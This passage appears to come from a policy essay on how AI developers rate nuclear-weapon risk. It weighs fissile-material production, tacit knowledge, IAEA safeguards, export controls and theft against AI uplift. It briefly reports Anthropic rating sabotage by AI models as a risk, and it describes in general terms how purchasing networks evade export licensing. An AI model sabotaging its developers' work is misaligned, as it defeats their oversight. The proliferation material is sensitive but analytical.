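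Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was more sympathetic to the concern behind the project. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risks it was worried about, and warned that people can put too much trust in conclusions from classified work. His criticism applies whether the undisclosed result is alarming or reassuring. Without that result, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is relying on physical barriers, institutional barriers or gaps in the model's knowledge.

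### The nuclear gap in Anthropic's risk documents

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four categories of catastrophic risk, none of which is nuclear:

| Category | Anthropic's overall rating |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
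| Automated research and development | Very low |

These ratings describe the risk that remains after Anthropic's precautions. For known types of chemical and biological weapon, its more capable models have classifiers that check conversations as they happen, and controls against theft of the model. Without that protection, the risk from the same models might not be "very low". The lack of a nuclear rating is therefore not enough reason to rank nuclear risk below the risks that were rated.

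Anthropic says it concentrates on a small number of particularly salient risks. It says it includes sabotage by AI models because the harm could approach that of the worst risks it considers, and because such sabotage is at least plausible if models become as capable as Anthropic's own research scientists. The company also hopes to gain early experience with problems it expects to matter later.

If Anthropic judged nuclear weapons by the same standards, it may have found a nuclear catastrophe too unlikely, or it may have thought that a small group's single bomb would do too little damage compared with a pandemic. Its category for novel weapons concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which a nuclear war could cause but one crude device might not. The explanation based on damage wouldn't depend on treaties or on the scarcity of fissile material.

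Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same gap. Its first weapons threshold applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and then use them. The second applies to models that could replace the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

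Anthropic sets out these thresholds without explaining why they omit nuclear weapons. It says only that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage policy and other research address further concerns.

In its second threshold, Anthropic regards scarce human expertise as the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum considers access to material the main bottleneck for nuclear weapons. A model might supply expertise but can't supply uranium, so on this view AI matters more for biology. Anthropic doesn't draw this contrast, but it could explain the gap.

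Another of the policy's thresholds could still cover nuclear weapons. This threshold applies to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in areas where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic gives weapons development as an example. Such a threshold is relevant to a government laboratory that already has fissile material. Anthropic's evaluations for it currently cover only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess.

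### Shared opinions and the EU's rules

The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of these organisations to say openly that nuclear risk is lower. It credits both physical barriers and security frameworks but does not say how much each contributes, so readers cannot tell how much the rating should change if the treaty collapsed or enrichment became easy.

The Forum is also not entirely independent of the developers. It speaks for the companies that develop the models, and OpenAI names it among the bodies whose feedback informs its risk assessments. OpenAI also says that a framework from Meta partly informed its five criteria for tracking a risk. If several of these documents agree that nuclear weapons deserve less attention, their agreement may reflect a single judgement that the companies share.

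Regulation has kept nuclear weapons among the risks that AI developers assess. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a single risk. The code makes developers consider nuclear weapons, but it doesn't specify how the nuclear risk compares with the biological one. A company can meet the requirement with detailed biological tests and a paragraph on why nuclear weapons are different, which is roughly what OpenAI published.

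| Document or project | Treatment of nuclear weapons | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | Tracked, with one score for all CBRN threats | Biological and chemical materials are less demanding to obtain |
| OpenAI, o1 system card (2024) | Tested separately by nine specialists and with two question sets | Part of the CBRN tracking then in force |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Not tracked; a research category | Doesn't meet the five criteria; no ground given for which one it fails |
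| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Covered, but with no nuclear threshold | Fissile material, equipment, ballistics, expertise and classified information; hard to study outside a classified setting |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) | No nuclear level among the ratings | Follows the tracked categories of 2025 |
| Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration | Tested, results not published; classifier built | No rating to explain |
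| Anthropic, Risk Report (2026) | Not among the four rated categories | A general focus on the most salient risks |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | No nuclear threshold | No ground given alongside the thresholds |
| Frontier Model Forum (2026) | Rated lower than biological and cyber risk | Physical barriers and security frameworks together |
| EU Code of Practice | Grouped with other CBRN threats for assessment | No separate nuclear rating to explain |

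## How hard it is to produce fissile material

OpenAI lists access to fissile material among the physical barriers to a nuclear weapon, and the Frontier Model Forum considers access to good nuclear material the main bottleneck. The reasoning behind such statements goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without fissile material.
2. Making fissile material takes a large, slow and expensive industrial effort.
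3. An AI system supplies information, not an industry.
4. So an AI system adds little to anyone's chance of getting a nuclear weapon.

Nobody disputes that a weapon needs fissile material, but the argument covers only people who would have to produce their own, not thieves.

The main disagreement is over how much industry a country needs to produce fissile material. In 1945 it needed a vast amount. There is a serious argument that this stopped being true for most countries decades ago, and if so, the claim about information should be reexamined too.

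### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

People usually cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that producing fissile material is the hard part of building a bomb. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, drawn from the study behind Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit* (1998), breaks down the $1.9 billion the project had cost by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took 63% of the money, and Hanford, which produced plutonium, took another 21%. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4%.

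The United States spent about twenty times as much on the two production sites as on the design laboratory. The project was still affordable for a country at war. It cost about $20 billion in 1996 dollars up to August 1945, less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks.

These shares probably exaggerate what a later country would have to spend on material. More than half of the budget went to two Oak Ridge plants that enriched uranium in different ways. The Americans pursued several methods at once because they didn't know which would succeed, but a country that started later could choose one.

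Cost is also a poor measure of difficulty. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists of technology, wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected producing the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos received four per cent of the project's budget but ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

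The Americans ran short of fissile material. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, that they could not have produced enough uranium-235 for a second uranium bomb before January 1946.

### A bomb design on paper

In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how hard it would be for a newcomer to design a nuclear weapon. It gave the job to a few young physicists who had doctorates but no weapons experience and no access to secret information. By 1967 they had produced a paper design that the laboratory judged credible. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country would be next to get the bomb.

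The experiment partly supports the physical-barrier argument. If a few novices could produce a credible design without AI, or even the internet, then design wasn't the main thing keeping weapons rare, and a chatbot that helps with design now adds less. That makes the difficulty of getting material more important, but the experiment didn't test how difficult that is, because the physicists didn't have to produce any uranium or plutonium.

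A credible design is also some way from a working bomb. The Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, and according to Dennis its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, but they were deliberately trying to build something very different from the Los Alamos weapons, so the failures are weaker evidence about someone who wants only a crude device.

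### Small teams and simple centrifuges

Scott Kemp made the best-known case against the claim that producing fissile material takes a large industry. In a 2014 article, he argued that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, because the task has stayed the same while countries have become more capable. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, he thinks access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

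Kemp's evidence comes from past centrifuge programmes in 20 countries, which he describes in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a collection from the US Army War College. Fourteen of the countries developed centrifuges good enough for weapons production without foreign assistance. The independent programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to reach a design ready for mass production.

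The teams were small and not especially distinguished. American and British engineers who began in 1960 knew essentially nothing about centrifuges and had modest educations by Manhattan Project standards. Neither team had more than 15 technical staff, and both had a usable design in about 15 months. Australia's programme took almost six years, the longest on Kemp's list, but it started with three people and never had more than six.

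These figures cover research and development. A country must then make the machines in quantity and run a plant, which Kemp considers a larger but technically easier job.

Costs have fallen too. Kemp, quoted by Milan, estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The largest wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and, by Brookings' figures, cost about $5.8 billion in 1996 dollars, nearly 300 times as much. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Oak Ridge plant could process far more uranium, but the drop in cost would remain even after a large adjustment for capacity.

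Kemp adds that once-secret studies by the American and British governments support his view. If he is right, "large, slow and expensive" describes the methods of the 1940s, not a permanent property of uranium. The physical barrier would still exist, but most governments could overcome it.

### How far the centrifuge history goes

Kemp's history is better evidence about industrial countries than about poor ones. More than half of his 20 cases were industrial countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Sweden. An American engineer in 1960 may have known nothing about centrifuges, but he worked in a country full of suppliers, skilled machinists and universities. Kemp concludes that simple centrifuges are "probably" within the technical ability of nearly any country, including many or most developing ones. He bases this on how little the successful teams started with,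 but there are far fewer examples of developing countries that built centrifuges alone.

The list may also be missing some failures. It includes Libya, whose programme never worked, but a government that tried for a year and quietly gave up might have left no record.

Some countries, such as Pakistan and Iran, obtained centrifuge technology from abroad. According to Kemp, China, Pakistan, India, Iran, South Africa and Brazil all had programmes before any help arrived, and these had either already succeeded or almost certainly would have without it. He thinks the help even slowed Pakistan down, because A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, brought home incomplete plans for an advanced machine that was much harder to make than a basic one.

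That is a reasonable answer about Pakistan's choice of machine. But "almost certainly would have" is a judgement about what the programmes would have done without Khan, and we can't test it.

### Knowledge that isn't in the documents

The Pakistani case also shows that a stolen document can be of little use to people who don't know how to use it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols and copy it, but nobody has written tacit knowledge down, and perhaps nobody can. A bread recipe is explicit, but knowing by feel when the dough is ready is tacit, and most people learn it by making a few bad loaves.

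MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They drew on the history of the weapons' spread and on designers' recollections of their work. If all the designers stopped and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the work rather than copy it.

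Dennis notes that the Soviet Union obtained documents on the American bomb through the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet still spent four years building a nuclear industry and working out methods that the Americans already had. He also cites, with some caution, news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. He thinks the gift did very little to speed up Pakistan's own programme.

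Dennis doesn't think a lack of tacit knowledge stops a programme, but he expects it to cause more early failures, higher costs and delays while people learn by trial and error. The delays give other governments time to act, so the usefulness of this physical barrier depends partly on institutions using that time.

Most of this evidence is about designing and building the weapon, while Kemp writes about enriching uranium, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In Kemp's cases, engineers who knew nothing about centrifuges generally learned the skill in a year or two. But he also gives evidence that experience is valuable. By his account, only South Africa and Iraq received foreign help that was sound and early enough to speed up their centrifuge work, and both got it from experienced German engineers. Khan's customers got unreliable help and a difficult design.

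Tacit knowledge can also become less necessary. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now a laboratory can buy a machine and train someone to run it. A task's difficulty in 1960 or 1995 is therefore an uncertain guide to its difficulty now, even without considering whether AI could take over some of the technician's role.

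### Why later bomb projects went badly

Later bomb projects did much worse than earlier ones, whereas they should have gone faster and failed less often if bombs had become technically easier to build. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013), an essay that draws on Hymans's 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts 17 projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to making a bomb.

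| Start of project | Projects | Successes by 2013 | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Hymans, a political scientist, blames bad management. In the early projects, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects took place in developing countries where a ruler could easily interfere in technical decisions, reward flatterers and drive out competent people.

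Lack of money doesn't explain why projects failed. Countries whose projects failed had an average income per head of $5,520 when they started, compared with $3,773 for countries whose projects succeeded (both in 1990 dollars). Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium.

China looks like a counterexample because it was poor and in turmoil but still tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting its program. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty and protected his scientists. The bomb came three years ahead of schedule. If the project had only kept to its schedule, it would have run into Mao's Cultural Revolution, which sent many of the country's nuclear scientists to work on farms.

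Hymans also doubts that a badly run project gains much from outside expertise, because its leaders can't tell the experts from the frauds. In 1948 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of a secret laboratory to achieve controlled nuclear fusion. Richter claimed success and Perón announced it to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment. By then Perón had lost the support of Argentina's own physicists.

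The break in Hymans's figures comes in 1970, the year the NPT took effect, so the treaty is an obvious rival explanation. Hymans argues that it explains only a small part of the change, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s and projects were already going badly in the 1970s and 1980s.

That is a good argument about inspections, but the treaty could still have had an indirect effect. After 1970, well-run countries such as Sweden and Japan could have tried to build a bomb and didn't. If the treaty helped persuade such countries not to try, the ones still trying would have been worse at it on average, and the success rate would have fallen even though bombs were no harder to build. Hymans treats the countries that abstained as a separate puzzle, but they matter for measuring difficulty too, because we never see how quickly they would have succeeded.

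### What Kemp and Hymans disagree about

Kemp and Hymans measure different things. Kemp covers countries that developed centrifuges, many of which never tried to make a bomb, while Hymans covers committed bomb projects, from the decision to build a bomb to the first test or usable weapon. A country could have a good centrifuge design after two years and still need another fifteen to get everything else right.

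Kemp and Hymans both regard running a research programme as the hard part. Kemp told MIT News that it would remain an important barrier only for "a small subset of future proliferators", while Hymans thinks the problem affects most developing countries. Their disagreement is therefore about how many governments can manage a long technical project successfully, rather than about uranium.

Hymans published before Kemp, so his work isn't a reply to Kemp. Jenkins commented favourably on Kemp's article when it appeared, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but doubted that one article would resolve the underlying question. He wrote that American specialists had argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the technology or change governments' reasons for wanting a weapon.

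### Can information replace industry?

A chatbot can supply information, but it can't pour concrete or machine a part. The early history of the centrifuge shows that information can still matter a great deal to people who already have some engineering ability.

Between 1958 and 1960 the US government released reports on centrifuges by an engineer who had worked on them as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. American officials soon regretted this and asked other Western countries to keep their research secret, but the basic information was already public. Over the next two decades, nine more countries started programmes, including Israel, France, Japan and Brazil. None of them had been supplied with a factory, and Kemp says almost all of them used the released reports as their starting point.

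Some of these countries would probably have worked it out themselves eventually, and an AI system that repeats information from 1960 gives no uplift now. But the example shows that information alone was once enough to change which countries had enrichment programmes.

The two claims also depend on each other. When enrichment took 12,000 workers and a 44-acre plant, good advice would have solved a small part of a country's problem. If it takes a few dozen people, skill and advice make up much more of what the country lacks. So if Kemp is right about the industry, information is less likely to be a minor ingredient, although it would help only if those people couldn't already get it.

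### Small groups

The physical-barrier argument is strong for a small group that wants to make its own fissile material. Hymans calls the idea that terrorists could build a bomb by themselves "a fantasy". Committed governments with large budgets have failed to build one, even though they could work openly on their own territory.

Kemp is less definite. He writes that a centrifuge programme "may still be outside the capability of loosely organized terrorist groups", but that a small engineering firm with a few dozen people could manage one. Such a firm has advantages that a terrorist group usually lacks, such as a lawful reason to order equipment, stable premises and employees who don't expect to be arrested. Some of these advantages are institutional, because policing forces a terrorist group to hide, which makes all of its work harder.

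No group of this kind is known to have produced weapon material, and neither author expects one to do so easily. To change that, an AI system would have to help with recruitment, money, equipment, secrecy and years of practical work. The low rating is therefore reasonable for these groups as long as they must make the material themselves, and it rests mainly on physical barriers.

### States

For states, the claim that production is too hard is much shakier, but AI uplift could still be small. Imagine that 100 governments decide to make fissile material and that, as Kemp's argument implies, most of them would succeed without AI, say 90. A perfect AI system could raise the number of successes by only ten. The uplift would be small because the task is easy, which is the opposite of the reason in the physical-barrier argument. (AI might still save the other 90 some time.)

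Hymans's record leaves more room for improvement, because if only 30 of the 100 would succeed, a perfect system could in principle add 70 successes. But he attributes the failures to rulers who override their experts, and such a ruler could ignore a chatbot just as easily. On his account, the uplift may be small because these projects don't lack information.

So a developer could rate AI uplift to states as low on either view, but not simply because enrichment takes a huge industry. The two views differ on how safe the world is without AI. If Hymans is right, many governments that want a bomb will fail to get one, whereas if Kemp is right, most governments could make the material but don't.

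Specialists use the term "latency" when a state has the technical means to make a weapon but hasn't made one. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with centrifuges seem satisfied with having the option in case they need it. He worries most about states that have few ties to the rest of the world, believe they have made enemies of the superpowers, or fear for their existence.

For states like these, Kemp thinks restraint matters more than the difficulty of producing fissile material. If he is right, a low estimate of AI uplift could be accurate but not very reassuring, because a government that decided to build a weapon wouldn't need AI's help.

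## What safeguards, export controls and guards each prevent

If Kemp is right that most governments could make fissile material, technical difficulty can't be the main reason so few have built weapons. Institutions are the obvious alternative, but they can explain the low rating only if fissile material and the technology for making it already exist and could spread, and if treaties, inspections, licences and guards keep both from people who want weapons. In that case, the low rating depends on those institutions and should rise if they stop working.

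The first premise is easy to defend. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts, estimates that the world has about 1,810 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The second premise is harder to judge because it treats several institutions as one. Export licensing doesn't prevent theft, for instance, so it makes sense to ask whom each control obstructs.

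| Who wants a weapon, or sells the means | Safeguards | Export controls | Guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government diverting declared material | Likely to reveal it | Little effect | No obstacle, since they work for the government |
| A government building a secret plant | May reveal it, more easily with an Additional Protocol | A delay if it needs foreign parts | No obstacle |
| A network selling equipment | Little direct effect | The main obstacle | Little effect |
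| A group stealing material | Accounts may show the loss afterwards | Almost no effect | The main obstacle |

### How inspectors notice missing material

Safeguards begin with a government's declaration of what nuclear material it has and where. A resolution of IAEA member states, GC(68)/RES/12, describes the inspectors' task as verifying the "correctness and completeness" of such declarations. A declaration is correct if everything it lists is there, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

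Inspectors check correctness much as a shop takes stock. They start with the opening stock, add arrivals, subtract departures and compare the result with what they can measure. They can't measure everything every week, so they also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't stop them from opening it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the first goal of a return to Iran would be to check whether the inspectors' seals were intact and whether any material was missing, as Kelly reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

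In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

Even with all this equipment, inspectors usually check a random sample. Suppose a store has 1,000 identical containers and a government has emptied ten of them. If inspectors open 100 at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one empty container. For a 90% chance, they would have to open a little over 200. If one container held all the material the government needed, opening 100 would give a 10% chance of finding the empty one. Inspectors therefore need to know how much material a government would want to divert, which is one reason the agency plans around significant quantities.

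Factories that handle powders and liquids are harder to check than stores of sealed containers. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even an honest operator's books would rarely balance exactly, so a small diversion could look like a measurement error. Inspectors can take stock more often and watch the process itself, but the accounts alone wouldn't show for certain whether plutonium had been diverted.

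### How quickly they need to notice

Detecting a diversion is of little use after the government has built the weapon, so the IAEA sets timeliness goals, which are listed in its glossary. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or unirradiated highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for natural or low enriched uranium. The agency can relax the three-month goal in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

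These periods roughly match the time a government would need to turn each material into weapon components. But the agency estimates that this would take under two weeks for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, so a government that had secretly prepared everything else might finish the components before a monthly check. The goal still makes such a plan risky, because the government couldn't be sure when inspectors would notice or how quickly other countries would react.

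Inspectors also need access. In June 2026 the IAEA's board (2026) noted that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, which made the check "long overdue according to standard safeguards practice". The agency had warned Iran in January that it couldn't rule out diversion without declarations, reports and access, according to an IAEA report on Iran (2026). This meant that inspectors couldn't confirm the uranium was all still there, not that they had found a diversion.

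### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access and requires governments to report the manufacture of certain centrifuge parts and the export of specialised nuclear equipment. If one country reports selling equipment that the buyer's declarations don't explain, inspectors have reason to ask about it.

By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, as the European Union noted in its June statement. Some of the other states do have nuclear activities to inspect. Brazil, for example, enriches uranium and had no protocol in force in mid-2025.

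The agency can't inspect everything equally closely, so it estimates how each government might get a weapon and how long each route would take. It calls a route near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five, and long term if five or more. It checks short routes and routes that use sensitive material more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states that have the protocol and a clean overall finding.

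The physical difficulty of enrichment therefore helps inspectors as well as obstructing governments. If a country needs six years to build a plant, inspectors have several chances to notice the work and can spend more of their time elsewhere. If enrichment were easier, the same inspectors would have less time to detect a plant and more countries to monitor.

### Why detection isn't prevention

IAEA inspectors can't confiscate uranium or arrest anyone. If they find a serious problem, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, can veto a resolution. A government allied with one of them may therefore expect to avoid sanctions for many violations.

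Safeguards prevent diversion mainly by making governments fear punishment. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion, but other governments have only a one-in-three chance of punishing it seriously once it is detected. The diverting government then faces a 30% chance of serious punishment. Better cameras could raise that to at most about 33%, whereas a guaranteed response would raise it to 90%. A government that thinks its survival depends on a bomb might take the risk in any of these cases.

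Inspection is still useful despite that weakness. Most governments aren't desperate, and early detection gives a country's neighbours time for diplomacy, sanctions or military action. Inspection also reassures countries that might otherwise build weapons because they suspect each other.

### Export licences and the people who get round them

An export licence matters when a government needs something it can't make, or can't make quickly. The seller applies to its own authorities, who ask what the item is, who will use it and for what, and can refuse. Many governments can also require a licence for goods that aren't on any control list if they suspect a link to a weapons programme. A refusal may force the buyer to accept worse equipment or spend years developing its own, and even an enquiry can alert intelligence agencies that someone is trying to buy the item.

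Buyers respond to export controls by disguising their orders. A purchasing network can set up a trading company in a third country, name a factory or university as the customer and spread an order across several suppliers. Licensing officials mostly see paperwork and may have no practical way to find out where a machine is a year after it arrives.

These networks also exposed a gap in the NPT, which binds governments but not private traders. In April 2004, a few months after A. Q. Khan's sales network became public, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also account for and protect the relevant materials, police their borders and control exports. The resolution also binds India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT.

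Resolution 1540 is the closest thing to a worldwide legal rule against private nuclear trade, but enforcement is up to each country, and a country can pass a good law and then employ too few people to enforce it. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them in detail. A committee collects reports from governments and helps arrange assistance, but it has no inspectors.

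### Guards and the world's 1,810 tonnes

People usually use "the non-proliferation regime" to mean safeguards and export controls. But most of the world's fissile material is in countries where NPT inspections barely apply. The table gives IPFM's estimates for the start of 2025, in tonnes.

| Material | Amount | Under international safeguards or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for them | About 1,100 | None |
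| Other highly enriched uranium | About 140 | About 8 |
| Plutonium in weapons or available for them | About 140 | None |
| Other separated plutonium | About 430 | About 165 |

Less than a tenth of the total is under international safeguards or monitoring, even counting about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but probably isn't inspecting. Countries without nuclear weapons have about 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, roughly a third of 1% of the world's stock.

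The United Kingdom alone stores 140.9 tonnes of civilian plutonium, including 21.7 tonnes that Japan owns, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). At 8 kg each, that is more than 17,000 significant quantities.

The main treaty on guarding nuclear material is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It opened for signature in 1980 and originally dealt mostly with material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 also requires members to protect civilian facilities and any civilian material they use, store or move at home. Members must criminalize theft and sabotage and cooperate in recovering stolen material.

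The amended convention still leaves each government responsible for its own security, and there is no equivalent of an IAEA safeguards inspector to test the guards. It also excludes material that governments use or keep for military purposes, which is most of the world's stock, since more than two-thirds is in weapons or available for them.

An army probably guards its warheads better than a university guards a research reactor, so military material isn't necessarily easier to steal. But outsiders have to rely on what a government tells them about its security, and governments have good reasons not to publish the details. The Frontier Model Forum notes that keeping facility layouts, transport schedules and security arrangements from attackers is part of the protection.

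The stock is also unlikely to shrink soon. Russia formally left an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium in October 2025, according to IPFM. The United States had ended its disposal programme that May and offered the surplus plutonium to industry. If companies take it, guards may have more sites and shipments to protect.

### What a group could do with stolen material

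Guards matter so much because a group that stole nuclear material might be able to build a bomb with it. Wier and Bunn (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, concluded that a nuclear attack was potentially within reach of a sophisticated, well-organised group, although it would be among the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt. They saw little reason to be confident that a highly capable group would fail once it had enough material. Access to material is therefore the main obstacle, and governments should concentrate on denying it.

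Bunn made the same point to Canadian parliamentarians, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He said nature was "both kind and cruel" because fissile material is too hard for any plausible terrorist group to make, but the rest is "not as hard as we would like".

This view has directly influenced the debate about AI. Lackner and Kara cite the 2006 article when they discuss access to material as the main bottleneck. Their paper and the Frontier Model Forum's update came out of the same workshops, which the Forum funded, so the two documents' agreement on the bottleneck should not be counted as two independent findings.

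Sceptics think the focus on material makes the rest of a plot sound too easy. Michael Levi, in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), argues that a plot has to get past a system of defences, including police, intelligence agencies and border checks, and survive the group's own mistakes. No single defence therefore needs to be perfect. A group also can't practise much, and its leaders may choose a simpler attack for fear of failing.

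In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller lists 20 things that a group would have to get right, from finding a trustworthy seller to delivering the weapon. He calculates that with an even chance at each, the group would succeed less than once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2006 review essay, similarly calls the threat of terrorists building a crude weapon from acquired material "greatly exaggerated", but adds that nobody should dismiss it.

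Mueller's estimate depends on his list of steps, some of which overlap. A group that has managed the first ten is also probably unusually competent, so its chances at the next ten should be better. Bunn's illustrative figures give a 5.6% chance of a detonation per attempt, about 59,000 times Mueller's estimate of roughly one in a million. There have been too few real attempts to check either estimate.

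If an AI system raised the chance of success at each of Mueller's 20 steps from one in three to one in two, the relative uplift would be more than 3,000-fold, but the absolute uplift would be only about 0.0001 percentage points. If Mueller is right, nuclear terrorism could therefore stay very unlikely even with a very helpful AI system. The low rating depends much more on keeping fissile material secure if Wier and Bunn are closer to the truth.

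### The control that matters for small groups

Most AI assessments are about individuals or small groups, who would have to obtain fissile material that already exists. Guarded storage stops them, along with police and intelligence work that might catch them before or after a theft. NPT inspection does very little to stop them directly.

Even doubling IAEA inspections would not improve the physical protection of nuclear material, so the agency's inspections in 191 countries are not why nuclear uplift for a terrorist is low. A developer checking whether its rating for small groups is still right should look for news about thefts, guard forces and badly protected stores before news about treaty conferences.

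The Frontier Model Forum comes close to this conclusion. It suggests that, because material is the bottleneck, stress-testing security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on AI models. That is sensible, but it also suits an association of AI developers, because it leaves most of the work to others.

The treaty still helps a little against theft. It keeps down the number of stores of fissile material, and its safeguards require governments to keep proper accounts, which can help a site manager notice that an employee has been taking small amounts home.

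### Governments that could build a bomb but don't want one

Institutions may also seem to work so well on governments because most countries don't want nuclear weapons. If so, few governments would try to get them anyway, and it would be wrong to give institutions all the credit.

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three explanations of why governments want the bomb. They may face a serious military threat. Officials, scientists or politicians at home may stand to gain from a programme. Leaders may also see the bomb as a mark of a modern and important country. Each explanation also works in reverse. A government may hold back because it feels safe, because the people who would gain from a programme have lost power, or because a bomb would now make it look like an outlaw.

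Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro put more weight on security. In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), they argue that a government needs both a reason to build a bomb and an opportunity. A country with a reliable, powerful ally has less reason, because the ally protects it. A weak country without such an ally may have plenty of reason but little opportunity, because an enemy could attack before the bomb was finished. Fairly few countries therefore both want a bomb and can build one without being attacked first.

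South Korea's case shows how hard it is to separate these influences. In the 1970s its government feared that American troops would leave, and it began working towards a weapon. The United States threatened to withdraw its support and pressed both South Korea and France to abandon the sale of a French reprocessing plant. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the purchase in 1976. The alliance seems to have been the main influence, but Washington used it partly to block an export.

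If states decide whether to build nuclear weapons mainly on security grounds, the NPT might deserve only modest credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states. Under Sagan's prestige explanation, the treaty deserves more credit because it helped change the bomb from a status symbol into something most governments are expected to do without. In that case, the treaty matters even where inspectors never find anything.

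The institutional argument's second premise, that institutions keep weapons from those who want them, is weaker for states than it looks, because many of the countries that stayed non-nuclear didn't want weapons very much. An ally's promise of protection can also lose its value after one election. If that happened, more governments might try to build weapons, even with every inspector, licence and guard still in place and uranium no easier to enrich.

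## Past cases in which one barrier failed and the other held

Most countries without nuclear weapons face both barriers. They accept inspections and would find it hard to make fissile material, so their lack of weapons doesn't show which barrier is responsible. Cases in which only one barrier failed are more informative.

| | Material hard to get | Material at hand or within reach |
|---|---|---|
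| **Controls held** | Most countries without weapons | Japan |
| **Controls failed or didn't apply** | Libya; Iraq before 1991 | North Korea; Pakistan; thieves after the Soviet collapse |

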